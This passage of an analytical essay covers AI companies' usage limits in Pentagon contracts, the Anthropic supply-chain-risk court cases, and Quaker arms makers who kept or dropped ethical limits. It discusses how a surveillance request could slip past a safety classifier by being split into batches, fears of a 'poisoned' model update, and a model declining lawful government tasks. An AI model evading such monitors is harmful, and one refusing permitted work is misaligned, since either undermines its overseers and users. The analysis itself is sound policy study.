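| Surveillance at home | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with bought data | Not for mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No limit reported |
| Autonomous weapons | Not to direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Not "without appropriate human oversight and control" | No limit reported |
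| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google helps change them at the government's request | No terms reported |

The wording of Google's contract is ambiguous. The phrase about human oversight follows both surveillance and weapons, so it might qualify both. If it does, the Pentagon could carry out mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight. The contract also says that Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the limits as aspirational language without legal force. The reported wording supports his criticism, since it says how the Pentagon should use the system but denies Google a veto.

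OpenAI has better protection on paper. It says that its models will run only in the cloud, that it will operate the safeguards itself, and that its own engineers with security clearances will be involved. OpenAI can do these things itself, so it depends less on the Pentagon's honesty. Its argument that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons need a model on board, is less convincing. A drone that has lost its radio link may need a model on board, but a model in the cloud could choose the targets in advance, and the drone could then attack them without further contact.

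The contract language on weapons mostly repeats existing rules. It bans the AI system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* notes that Altman's earlier public commitment to human responsibility for the use of force also stayed close to Pentagon policy.

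OpenAI says that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon directive on testing autonomous weapons with a date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version, but it gives no date for "Department policy". If the Pentagon decided next year that some weapon no longer needed human control, it could argue that the ban no longer covered that weapon.

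Suppliers defend the weapons clause in particular by arguing from reliability. A crane maker can state the heaviest load its crane can lift without appearing to want control of the building site. Similarly, an AI company can say that its model makes too many mistakes to select human targets unsupervised. Anthropic used this reasoning in its usage policy, which described prohibited uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready".

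This is a good reason for a limit, but it does not settle who should decide when the model is ready. Under a flat ban, the supplier decides. OpenAI's contract instead refers to the Pentagon's own requirement for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, which leaves much of the judgment to the customer. The argument also weakens as models improve. A company that kept its ban after a model had passed every reasonable test would need a moral or legal objection. The reliability argument is also less useful to a supplier that objects to surveillance, because a model that does surveillance well may be more worrying than one that does it badly.

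Outsiders cannot check most of this, because OpenAI has published only parts of its contract. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that the public was being asked to take OpenAI's account on trust. In September it reported on contract documents it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to one heavily redacted document, the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. If the phrase had stayed in the agreement, it would have been in tension with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safeguards.

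### Three clauses and one database

Suppose a Pentagon office that protects military bases buys a year of phone location records from a commercial broker. The records cover 5 million residents of one state. The office wants an AI model to list everyone who regularly visits both a naval base and a foreign consulate.

The purchase may well be lawful. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. Some agencies take the view that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy, and the Court has not decided whether they are right. For this example, we assume they are.

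**A flat ban** might prohibit the customer from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans. This stops the project even though it is lawful. Such a ban is hard to draft because its terms are unclear. Monitoring five million people is certainly "mass" surveillance, but monitoring the 4,000 who live beside the base might not be, and "Americans" may leave out foreign students. A ban based only on the number of records would be more precise, but it could stop the Army from analysing its own payroll.

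**A restatement of existing law** might say that the customer will handle private information only as the Constitution and other applicable law allow. This has some value, because the supplier can claim breach of contract if the government breaks the law. But it adds no limit of its own, so any lawful project can go ahead. OpenAI's original terms of 28 February were close to this. They banned "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", in line with the laws they listed. That wording left room to argue that a limited search was not "unconstrained" and that purchased data was not "private".

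OpenAI changed the terms within days, after public criticism. The new language forbids the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It also rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data that the government has bought. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it. OpenAI said that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

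The amendment turned much of the restatement into a ban, which the base-security project would now breach on a plain reading. But the new text begins "consistent with applicable laws", and the Pentagon might read that phrase as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. That reading would make the words about bought data nearly pointless, so OpenAI has the better argument. The office could also say that it was looking for spies and did not intend to monitor ordinary residents. And "U.S. persons" normally means citizens and permanent residents, so visitors and people on temporary visas would have less protection.

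**A technical safeguard** does not depend on the law or the parties' intent. A classifier would try to recognise the request and block it or alert the supplier. But the model may receive only device numbers, times and map coordinates. A request to find devices that appear repeatedly near two places looks much the same as one made for a traffic study. The data doesn't show whether the government bought it or whose phones it covers. The office could also divide the records into 5,000 batches of 1,000 people each, and no single batch would look like mass surveillance.

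Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms. Suppose the Pentagon makes 100,000 requests a day, of which 50 involve bulk tracking. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 45 real cases and miss 5. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 23 would be real. Blocking every flagged request would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If the system only alerted the supplier, staff with security clearances would have to review more than 1,000 requests a day.

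Small changes to the facts separate the three designs further.

| Change to the case | Flat ban | Restatement of law | Technical safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the purchase and the analysis are lawful | Forbidden | Allowed | Blocked if the system recognises it |
| A court rules that the office needs a warrant and it has none | Forbidden | Forbidden | No change |
| Congress expressly authorises the project | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the contract fixes the old law | No change until somebody adjusts it |
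| The office wants only total visits by district | Depends on the definition of surveillance | Allowed | May be blocked by mistake |
| The office hides the project from the supplier | A breach that the supplier may never discover | No breach if the project is lawful | May be detected, unless the office splits up the work |

A supplier that mainly fears illegal conduct could accept a contract that restates the law and focus on detecting violations. A supplier that thinks the law is inadequate needs the contract to ban the uses it objects to, and it needs enough technical control to notice when the customer breaks the ban. The Pentagon can accept a restatement of the law most easily, since it has already promised to obey the law.

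OpenAI's amended agreement combines all three designs, which is probably the best a supplier can do while still allowing use for "all lawful purposes". The agreement also makes disagreements likely. If the base-security office says it is checking for spies and an OpenAI engineer says the office is tracking residents, the published terms include no rule for who decides.

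## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each declaration in a different court. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Anthropic's mission helps explain why it refused the terms, but its legal form seems to have had little effect on either result.

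### From agreement to ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, was meant to spread AI across the department. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

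The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

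On weapons, Anthropic thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, it feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could seek exceptions to the two bans by calling the company in real time. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role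 beyond the usage policy itself. The offer would have loosened Anthropic's limits, but it understandably alarmed the Pentagon, because an officer in the middle of an operation would have had to ask a private company for permission.

The argument became public in January and February. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had ordered on 9 January that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

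Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. The government does not dispute Heck's account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence.

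Lin thought these threats were inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. A government can need a product and distrust its maker, so the threats are not strictly contradictory, but an official who feared that Claude contained hidden sabotage would be unlikely to want to compel its delivery. Hegseth never invoked the act, so neither court had to decide whether the government can use it to force a supplier to abandon limits on use.

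Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The orders of 27 February to 6 March

President Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and others had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

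A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a shipyard that repaired destroyers from using Claude to write cruise advertisements. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the order, but Hegseth did not withdraw it.

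Among civilian agencies, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders to Anthropic the following week.

The formal justification came after Hegseth's post. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum one business day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the instruction to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news account of the appeal ruling, dates it to 6 March.

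### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41 of the United States Code. Congress created the section 3252 power after a 2010 Senate report warned that foreign-made components could carry counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let officials exclude a supplier without the ordinary debarment procedure, but the differences in their wording mattered a great deal.

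| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider class of information technology |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
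| Less intrusive measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | In advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under section 4713, so Anthropic could not put its whole case before one judge. On 9 March it sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders, and it petitioned the D.C. Circuit over section 4713. Section 3252 also restricts court review, but Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the restriction could not protect actions that went beyond the statute.

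On 26 March Lin issued an injunction suspending Anthropic's section 3252 designation and both social media orders until she could rule on the case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

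The panel was visibly divided at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Courthouse News.

Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, and Katsas wrote the opinion for himself and Rao.

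| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Control of a product that could deny the user a function, whatever the motive |
| Evidence | Thin, with signs of pretext | "Ample support" |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon reacted to a refused contract term |
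| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation struck down and agencies barred from carrying out the orders | Exclusion upheld |

### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude?

In a memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might "disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If Anthropic could do that, it would be a strong reason to exclude the company, even if it had done nothing wrong.

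Anthropic gave Lin detailed evidence that it has no access to the deployed copy of Claude and so cannot alter it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. The government offered nothing to contradict this. Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, and using the model does not change it. Claude Gov did include a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. To change how Claude behaved, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to use it.

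The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut Claude off or alter it before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the danger was a future model that Anthropic had "poisoned". Lin pointed out that many technology suppliers could hide something in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

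Katsas made a better argument for the Pentagon. When Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", he answered that it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help make chemical or biological weapons, for example, and to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might decline a lawful surveillance task even if the contract allowed it, without Anthropic accessing the deployed copy.

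Testing would catch many such refusals but not all of them. Suppose a new model declined 1% of lawful targeting requests at random. The chance that 1,000 test requests would all succeed is about 1 in 23,000, so the Pentagon would almost certainly notice. If the model declined only one request in 100,000, the same test would miss the problem 99% of the time. The Pentagon could keep using an older version it trusted, but not for long, because models improve every few months.

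The Pentagon could sensibly have this worry about any AI supplier, so it is a poor reason to single out Anthropic. OpenAI's published terms, for instance, give OpenAI more control over what the Pentagon gets than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov.

The courts also drew different lessons from two incidents. Lin noted that nobody had called it malicious when the commercial version of Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit emphasised that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".

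The other incident concerned a military operation abroad. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in it, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin stressed that the company had done nothing to stop the use and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it. The appeals court took the episode to show that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform when needed. Amodei's assurance eases the doubt about that operation more than it does about future ones.

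### Is an open refusal a supply chain risk?

Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks. Its key words are "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert", and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon leave. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Pentagon had also broken its own regulations, which required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

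The D.C. Circuit was interpreting broader wording. Under section 4713, "any person" can pose a risk, so Anthropic did not have to be an adversary. The dispute was over the phrase "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, describes how the majority relied on ordinary definitions, in which to manipulate is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and to deny is to "decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude by controlling how it behaves, and thereby denies some uses. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

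Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" in light of the words around it. A general term at the end of a list usually covers things similar to the specific ones before it, and this list includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

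The majority's reading has some support in the text. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it knew how to require a bad motive when it wanted one. But the reading is very broad. A company that programs its drones not to fly near airports controls their operation and denies users a function, so it would seem to meet the majority's definition even if it printed the restriction on the box. On Henderson's reading, the company would be a risk only if it had hidden the restriction or meant to sabotage the buyer.

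Officials would still have to find that excluding the maker was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Given how each court handled those conditions, they offer less protection than they appear to. Lin found boilerplate statements that the Pentagon had no milder option, but no sign that anyone had considered one. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

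The Pentagon could have taken the milder step of no longer buying Claude. Both sides agreed it was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help. The government replied that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin answered that ordinary debarment rules already restrict subcontracts above $45,000, although they exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might well cover some uses of Claude. The Pentagon therefore had a real concern about subcontractors, but Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it.

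The two rulings can both be right about the definition, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The D.C. Circuit's own decision matters more to other suppliers because section 4713 covers more products and people. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk a designation of its own.

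*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's account of the threats it had in mind supports the opposite reading. That criticism will persuade judges who think legislative history should help interpret a statute, but not those who think the words are clear enough without it.

### Retaliation or a failed negotiation?

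The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for speaking on public issues. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could then avoid liability by proving that it would have done the same without that speech.

Lin found strong evidence of retaliation in the government's own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had applied the same two limits for two years while receiving praise and a security clearance, and the Pentagon first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the newspapers. When Lin asked whether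 the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

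The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is the ultimatum of 24 February. Amodei had already published his essay and given his interview by then, and Hegseth was still willing to keep Anthropic as a supplier if it signed. Lin relied instead on a later filing in which the government said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. The filing seems weaker evidence than Hegseth's offer at the time.

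But a contract dispute with the Pentagon gave the government no reason to ban Claude from the Office of Personnel Management, or to forbid a defence contractor to use it for unrelated private business. Lin treated those measures as an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic. For the same reason, she refused to apply the more lenient test that courts use when the government acts only as a customer or employer, though she thought Anthropic would win under that test too.

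Retaliation therefore explains the wider bans better than the refused term does, but the reverse is true of the Pentagon's own exclusion. The court rulings do not fit this division exactly, because Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation. That designation had much the same practical effect as the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, and both relied on the same memorandum by Michael.

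### Notice before or after

Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government bars it from competing for contracts and publicly calls it a danger. Anthropic had known that the Pentagon disliked its terms but had not seen the factual case for calling it a supply chain risk. In its opening appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

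Lin held that this was too late. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's decision of 18 August in a case brought by Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That decision required the government to give notice first unless it could show a particular need for urgency. Lin thought advance notice would have mattered here because Anthropic could have quickly corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models.

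The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon's need to move quickly justified giving notice afterwards. The court added that even if section 4713 required advance notice, the error was harmless. Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The company could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped, because it had "already mounted a failed challenge".

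The claim that the Pentagon had to exclude Claude without delay is one of the weaker parts of the decision. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove the product, and Michael was still trying to agree on a contract the day after Hegseth signed the determination. The Pentagon could reply that every extra week let contractors build Claude into more systems, but a week's notice would have done little harm. Hegseth had also publicly declared his decision "final" before anyone asked him to reconsider it.

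### What part did corporate form play?

Anthropic told Lin's court that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Lin quoted this when describing the negotiations but did not use it in her legal reasoning, and she never relied on the company's PBC status or its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The D.C. Circuit did not mention either when it summarised the grounds for its decision. Its reading of section 4713 also makes them unlikely to matter, because under that reading a supplier's reasons for restricting its product are irrelevant, including reasons that come from its charter.

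Any supplier with the same limits could have made most of Anthropic's arguments, because ordinary corporations have the same rights to free speech and due process. Anthropic's legal form also did not compel it to refuse, so "erode the very purpose" was a claim about the company's purpose rather than its legal obligations.

Lin's account of the facts records no board vote or action by the trustees. Amodei and his staff negotiated, and Amodei announced the refusal. The trust may have had an indirect effect, since a chief executive can refuse a large customer more confidently if he knows that investors cannot easily replace the board. But nothing in the ruling shows that this influenced him.

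Anthropic's mission could have helped it indirectly under Lin's reading, because its long public record of arguing for AI safety offered an innocent explanation for the limits it set. The government treated the same record as a reason for suspicion. Hegseth called the company's position "defective altruism" and objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the military fights. He did not mention its charter or trustees, and his complaint would have applied equally to an ordinary company whose founders held the same views.

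### Sales and the continued use of Mythos

Much of the evidence about Anthropic's losses comes from forecasts it made for the lawsuit. It estimated that the full set of orders would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The effects it could document before Lin's first injunction were smaller. More than 100 business customers asked about the risks of dealing with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

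The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had since grown. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures. Her reasoning is fair, but the section 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout. The growth suggests that Anthropic could cope with losing the Pentagon's business, and that the greater danger came from orders that deterred others from doing business with it.

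It is unclear how much direct business Anthropic lost. Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but Lin reports that the government argued Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated.

Other parts of the government wanted more from Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, an effort to use its new Mythos model to find and fix security weaknesses in important software. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

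The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so its reported use of Mythos is especially awkward for the government. The 180-day removal period ran until early September, so the agency may not have broken any order. The government might also trust Anthropic to look for software flaws but not to support combat. But it gave Lin no evidence explaining why it wanted to use a sensitive new model from a company it had called an unacceptable threat.

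Contractors now face a narrower prohibition than the one Hegseth announced in February. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon refuse to deal with Anthropic and keep it out of subcontracts for Pentagon work. The shipyard in the earlier example could not use Claude to plan repairs to a destroyer, but it could probably still use it to advertise cruises. Keeping those uses separate may take more effort than it is worth. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many do, Anthropic could lose much of the business that Lin's judgment was supposed to protect.

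### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges instead of a panel of three. Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Anthropic could also ask the Supreme Court to take it. The exclusion stays in place until a court intervenes.

The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, on 2 April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, which has now come. Lin's final judgment has replaced the preliminary order, and it is unclear whether the government has appealed that judgment. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would have drawn opposite conclusions from largely the same evidence, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

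If Anthropic won every appeal, it would regain the right to compete for Pentagon work, but not its sales. Under Lin's judgment, the Pentagon can still lawfully end its contracts with the company and buy from a supplier that accepts its terms.

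## How did earlier military suppliers keep or lose their ethical limits?

Most earlier military suppliers either dropped their ethical limits or kept them by leaving the work to somebody else. A limit lasted only while the people who could change it still believed in it. The customer could usually get what it wanted from another supplier, or from the same one under new owners. These disputes are all well documented, whereas a company that never bids for military work leaves little evidence for historians, so the cases probably make ethical limits look weaker than they are.

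### A gunmaker and his Meeting

Some Quakers made guns in Birmingham for most of the eighteenth century, although their Christian denomination, the Religious Society of Friends, is largely pacifist. The historian Priya Satia, interviewed in Smithsonian magazine's *How British Gun Manufacturers Changed the Industrial World Lock, Stock and Barrel*, calls the Galtons, a Quaker family, the biggest gunmakers in the country.

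Central England Quakers' *From the Archives* (2018), an account based on local minutes, traces the dispute to a 1790 rule. The Yearly Meeting, the Quakers' national assembly, told Friends to reason kindly with members who made or sold "Instruments of War" and, if that failed, to treat them "as those we cannot own". It also warned against lending money or hiring out ships for war. The Yearly Meeting, not Galton, had the power to change this rule. The rule applied to members and not to their companies, so the most a local Meeting could do to a gunmaker was expel him.

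In 1795 the local Meeting sent three members to visit Samuel Galton and his son of the same name. By July the father had given up the business and its income. The son refused, and in January 1796 he gave the Meeting his reasons:

- His family had made guns for 70 years without any complaint from the Society.
- He had inherited the business, and all his capital was in it, so he could not leave until he found somewhere else to put the money.
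- A manufacturer is not responsible for what customers do with his goods.
- Quakers who objected to his trade should, to be consistent, stop paying taxes to a government that prepared for war.
- Nobody could take part in the industry of the Midlands without contributing to war.

*Empire of Guns (review)* (Garrison and Garrison, 2019) quotes him comparing himself to a farmer who grows barley or a distiller who makes spirits, and asking whether such people were responsible for drunkenness. The comparison is fairly weak, because most people who buy spirits don't mean to hurt anyone, whereas an army buys muskets to shoot people.

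Galton's point about other Quakers is harder to answer. Satia, in *Featured Faculty Research*, notes that Galton's relations the Lloyds and the Barclays owned banks that helped finance Britain's wars, and that the Lloyds had sold iron to his gun business. One of the three members who came to reason with him was a Sampson Lloyd. The 1790 rule also covered war loans, but Satia thinks that by singling out Galton, the Quakers excused other members who profited less directly.

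Galton also refused to promise that he would ever stop. According to Karl Pearson's summary of Galton's printed defence, in *The Ancestry of Francis Galton*, he wanted any withdrawal to come from his own feelings, not from outside pressure. The Meeting stopped accepting his money, then barred him from its business meetings, and on 19 August 1796 disowned him, ending his membership. He kept attending worship and seems to have kept giving money to a Quaker school and to the Yearly Meeting. Pearson remarked that if the Society really took the money, the disownment was "of a very specious character".

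Galton had told the Meeting in advance that he would ignore whatever it did, and he made guns for another eight years. He left the trade in 1804, became a banker, and later rejoined the Society. The Meeting's discipline may still have worked slowly, since he had said in 1796 that he needed somewhere to move his capital, and a bank was a good place for it. Wartime demand was making gunmakers rich when he left, so lack of business can't explain his departure.

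The army had plenty of other suppliers, so the state had little reason to care whether any one family had scruples. In the year Galton left, the Board of Ordnance, which bought the army's weapons, contracted with 11 gunmakers and 56 makers of barrels, locks, bayonets and ramrods. Williams's *Birmingham and Wellington's Muskets* credits that contract with the delivery of 1.6 million muskets. The state had prepared for production on this scale by choosing a design that was easy to make in large numbers and paying to train workers wherever a part ran short.

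### Chocolate and phosphorus

The owners and directors of later Quaker manufacturers had to settle the question among themselves. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, Cadbury, Fry and Rowntree, three Quaker companies that opposed the war, received an order for chocolate for British troops. DW's *Boer War chocolate found after 121 years* reports that they refused payment and left their names off. When Queen Victoria insisted, they put their names on some of the chocolate but not on the tins. The companies were able to limit what they gained from the war, but the soldiers still received the chocolate.

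Phosphorus was a harder case because it went into weapons. Albright & Wilson, a chemical company near Birmingham with Quaker founders, mostly sold phosphorus for matches until the First World War. It had no written rule against military work, so the decision was left to its directors. William Arthur Albright, the chairman, was a committed pacifist. Richard Threlfall, the chief technologist, was not a Quaker and had three sons in the services.

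In the spring of 1915 the government banned most phosphorus exports, which cut the company off from many of its customers. By late June it could not pay the half-yearly dividend on its ordinary shares. Meanwhile the government wanted phosphorus for the war. Albright gave £500 to the workers' pension fund to ease his conscience about war business, and warned that he would leave if the company helped with weapons experiments. The other directors told Threlfall to do as he liked. Albright and his cousin Henry Lloyd Wilson resigned in July. The first munitions order, for 350,000 phosphorus grenades, arrived in August.

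Their resignations kept the two men out of the arms trade but made it easier for the company to stay in it. Albright's ordinary shares went to Threlfall, the director keenest on war work, and practising Quakers lost their influence on the board. The company was still doing some munitions work in 1926. The Society did not expel the Quakers who stayed. Kenneth Wilson remained a director and was active in the same Birmingham Meeting as Albright, so the rule under which Galton had lost his membership had become more or less a matter of personal choice.

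The government would probably still have got its phosphorus if the whole board had resigned. By June 1915 it was already deciding what the company made and how much, and it took formal control in January 1916. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with a modern version of this power when he raised the Defense Production Act.

The war also damaged the company commercially. Foreign customers had found other suppliers, and the company had to buy back up to 1,000 tons of its own phosphorus from the government. It made a loss in 1921. Even a board with no pacifists might reasonably worry about this kind of dependence when deciding whether to take military work.

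### A foundation's statute and a hostile government

The German optics company Carl Zeiss had much stronger written protection than Albright & Wilson, but it did not rule out military work. Ernst Abbe, a physicist and partner in the company, created a foundation in 1889 and transferred his shares to it in 1891. Its statute, in force from 1896, also served as the constitution of the companies it owned. The Carl Zeiss Foundation's *Statute* lists his aims as preserving the companies, looking after their employees and paying for scientific research out of the profits.

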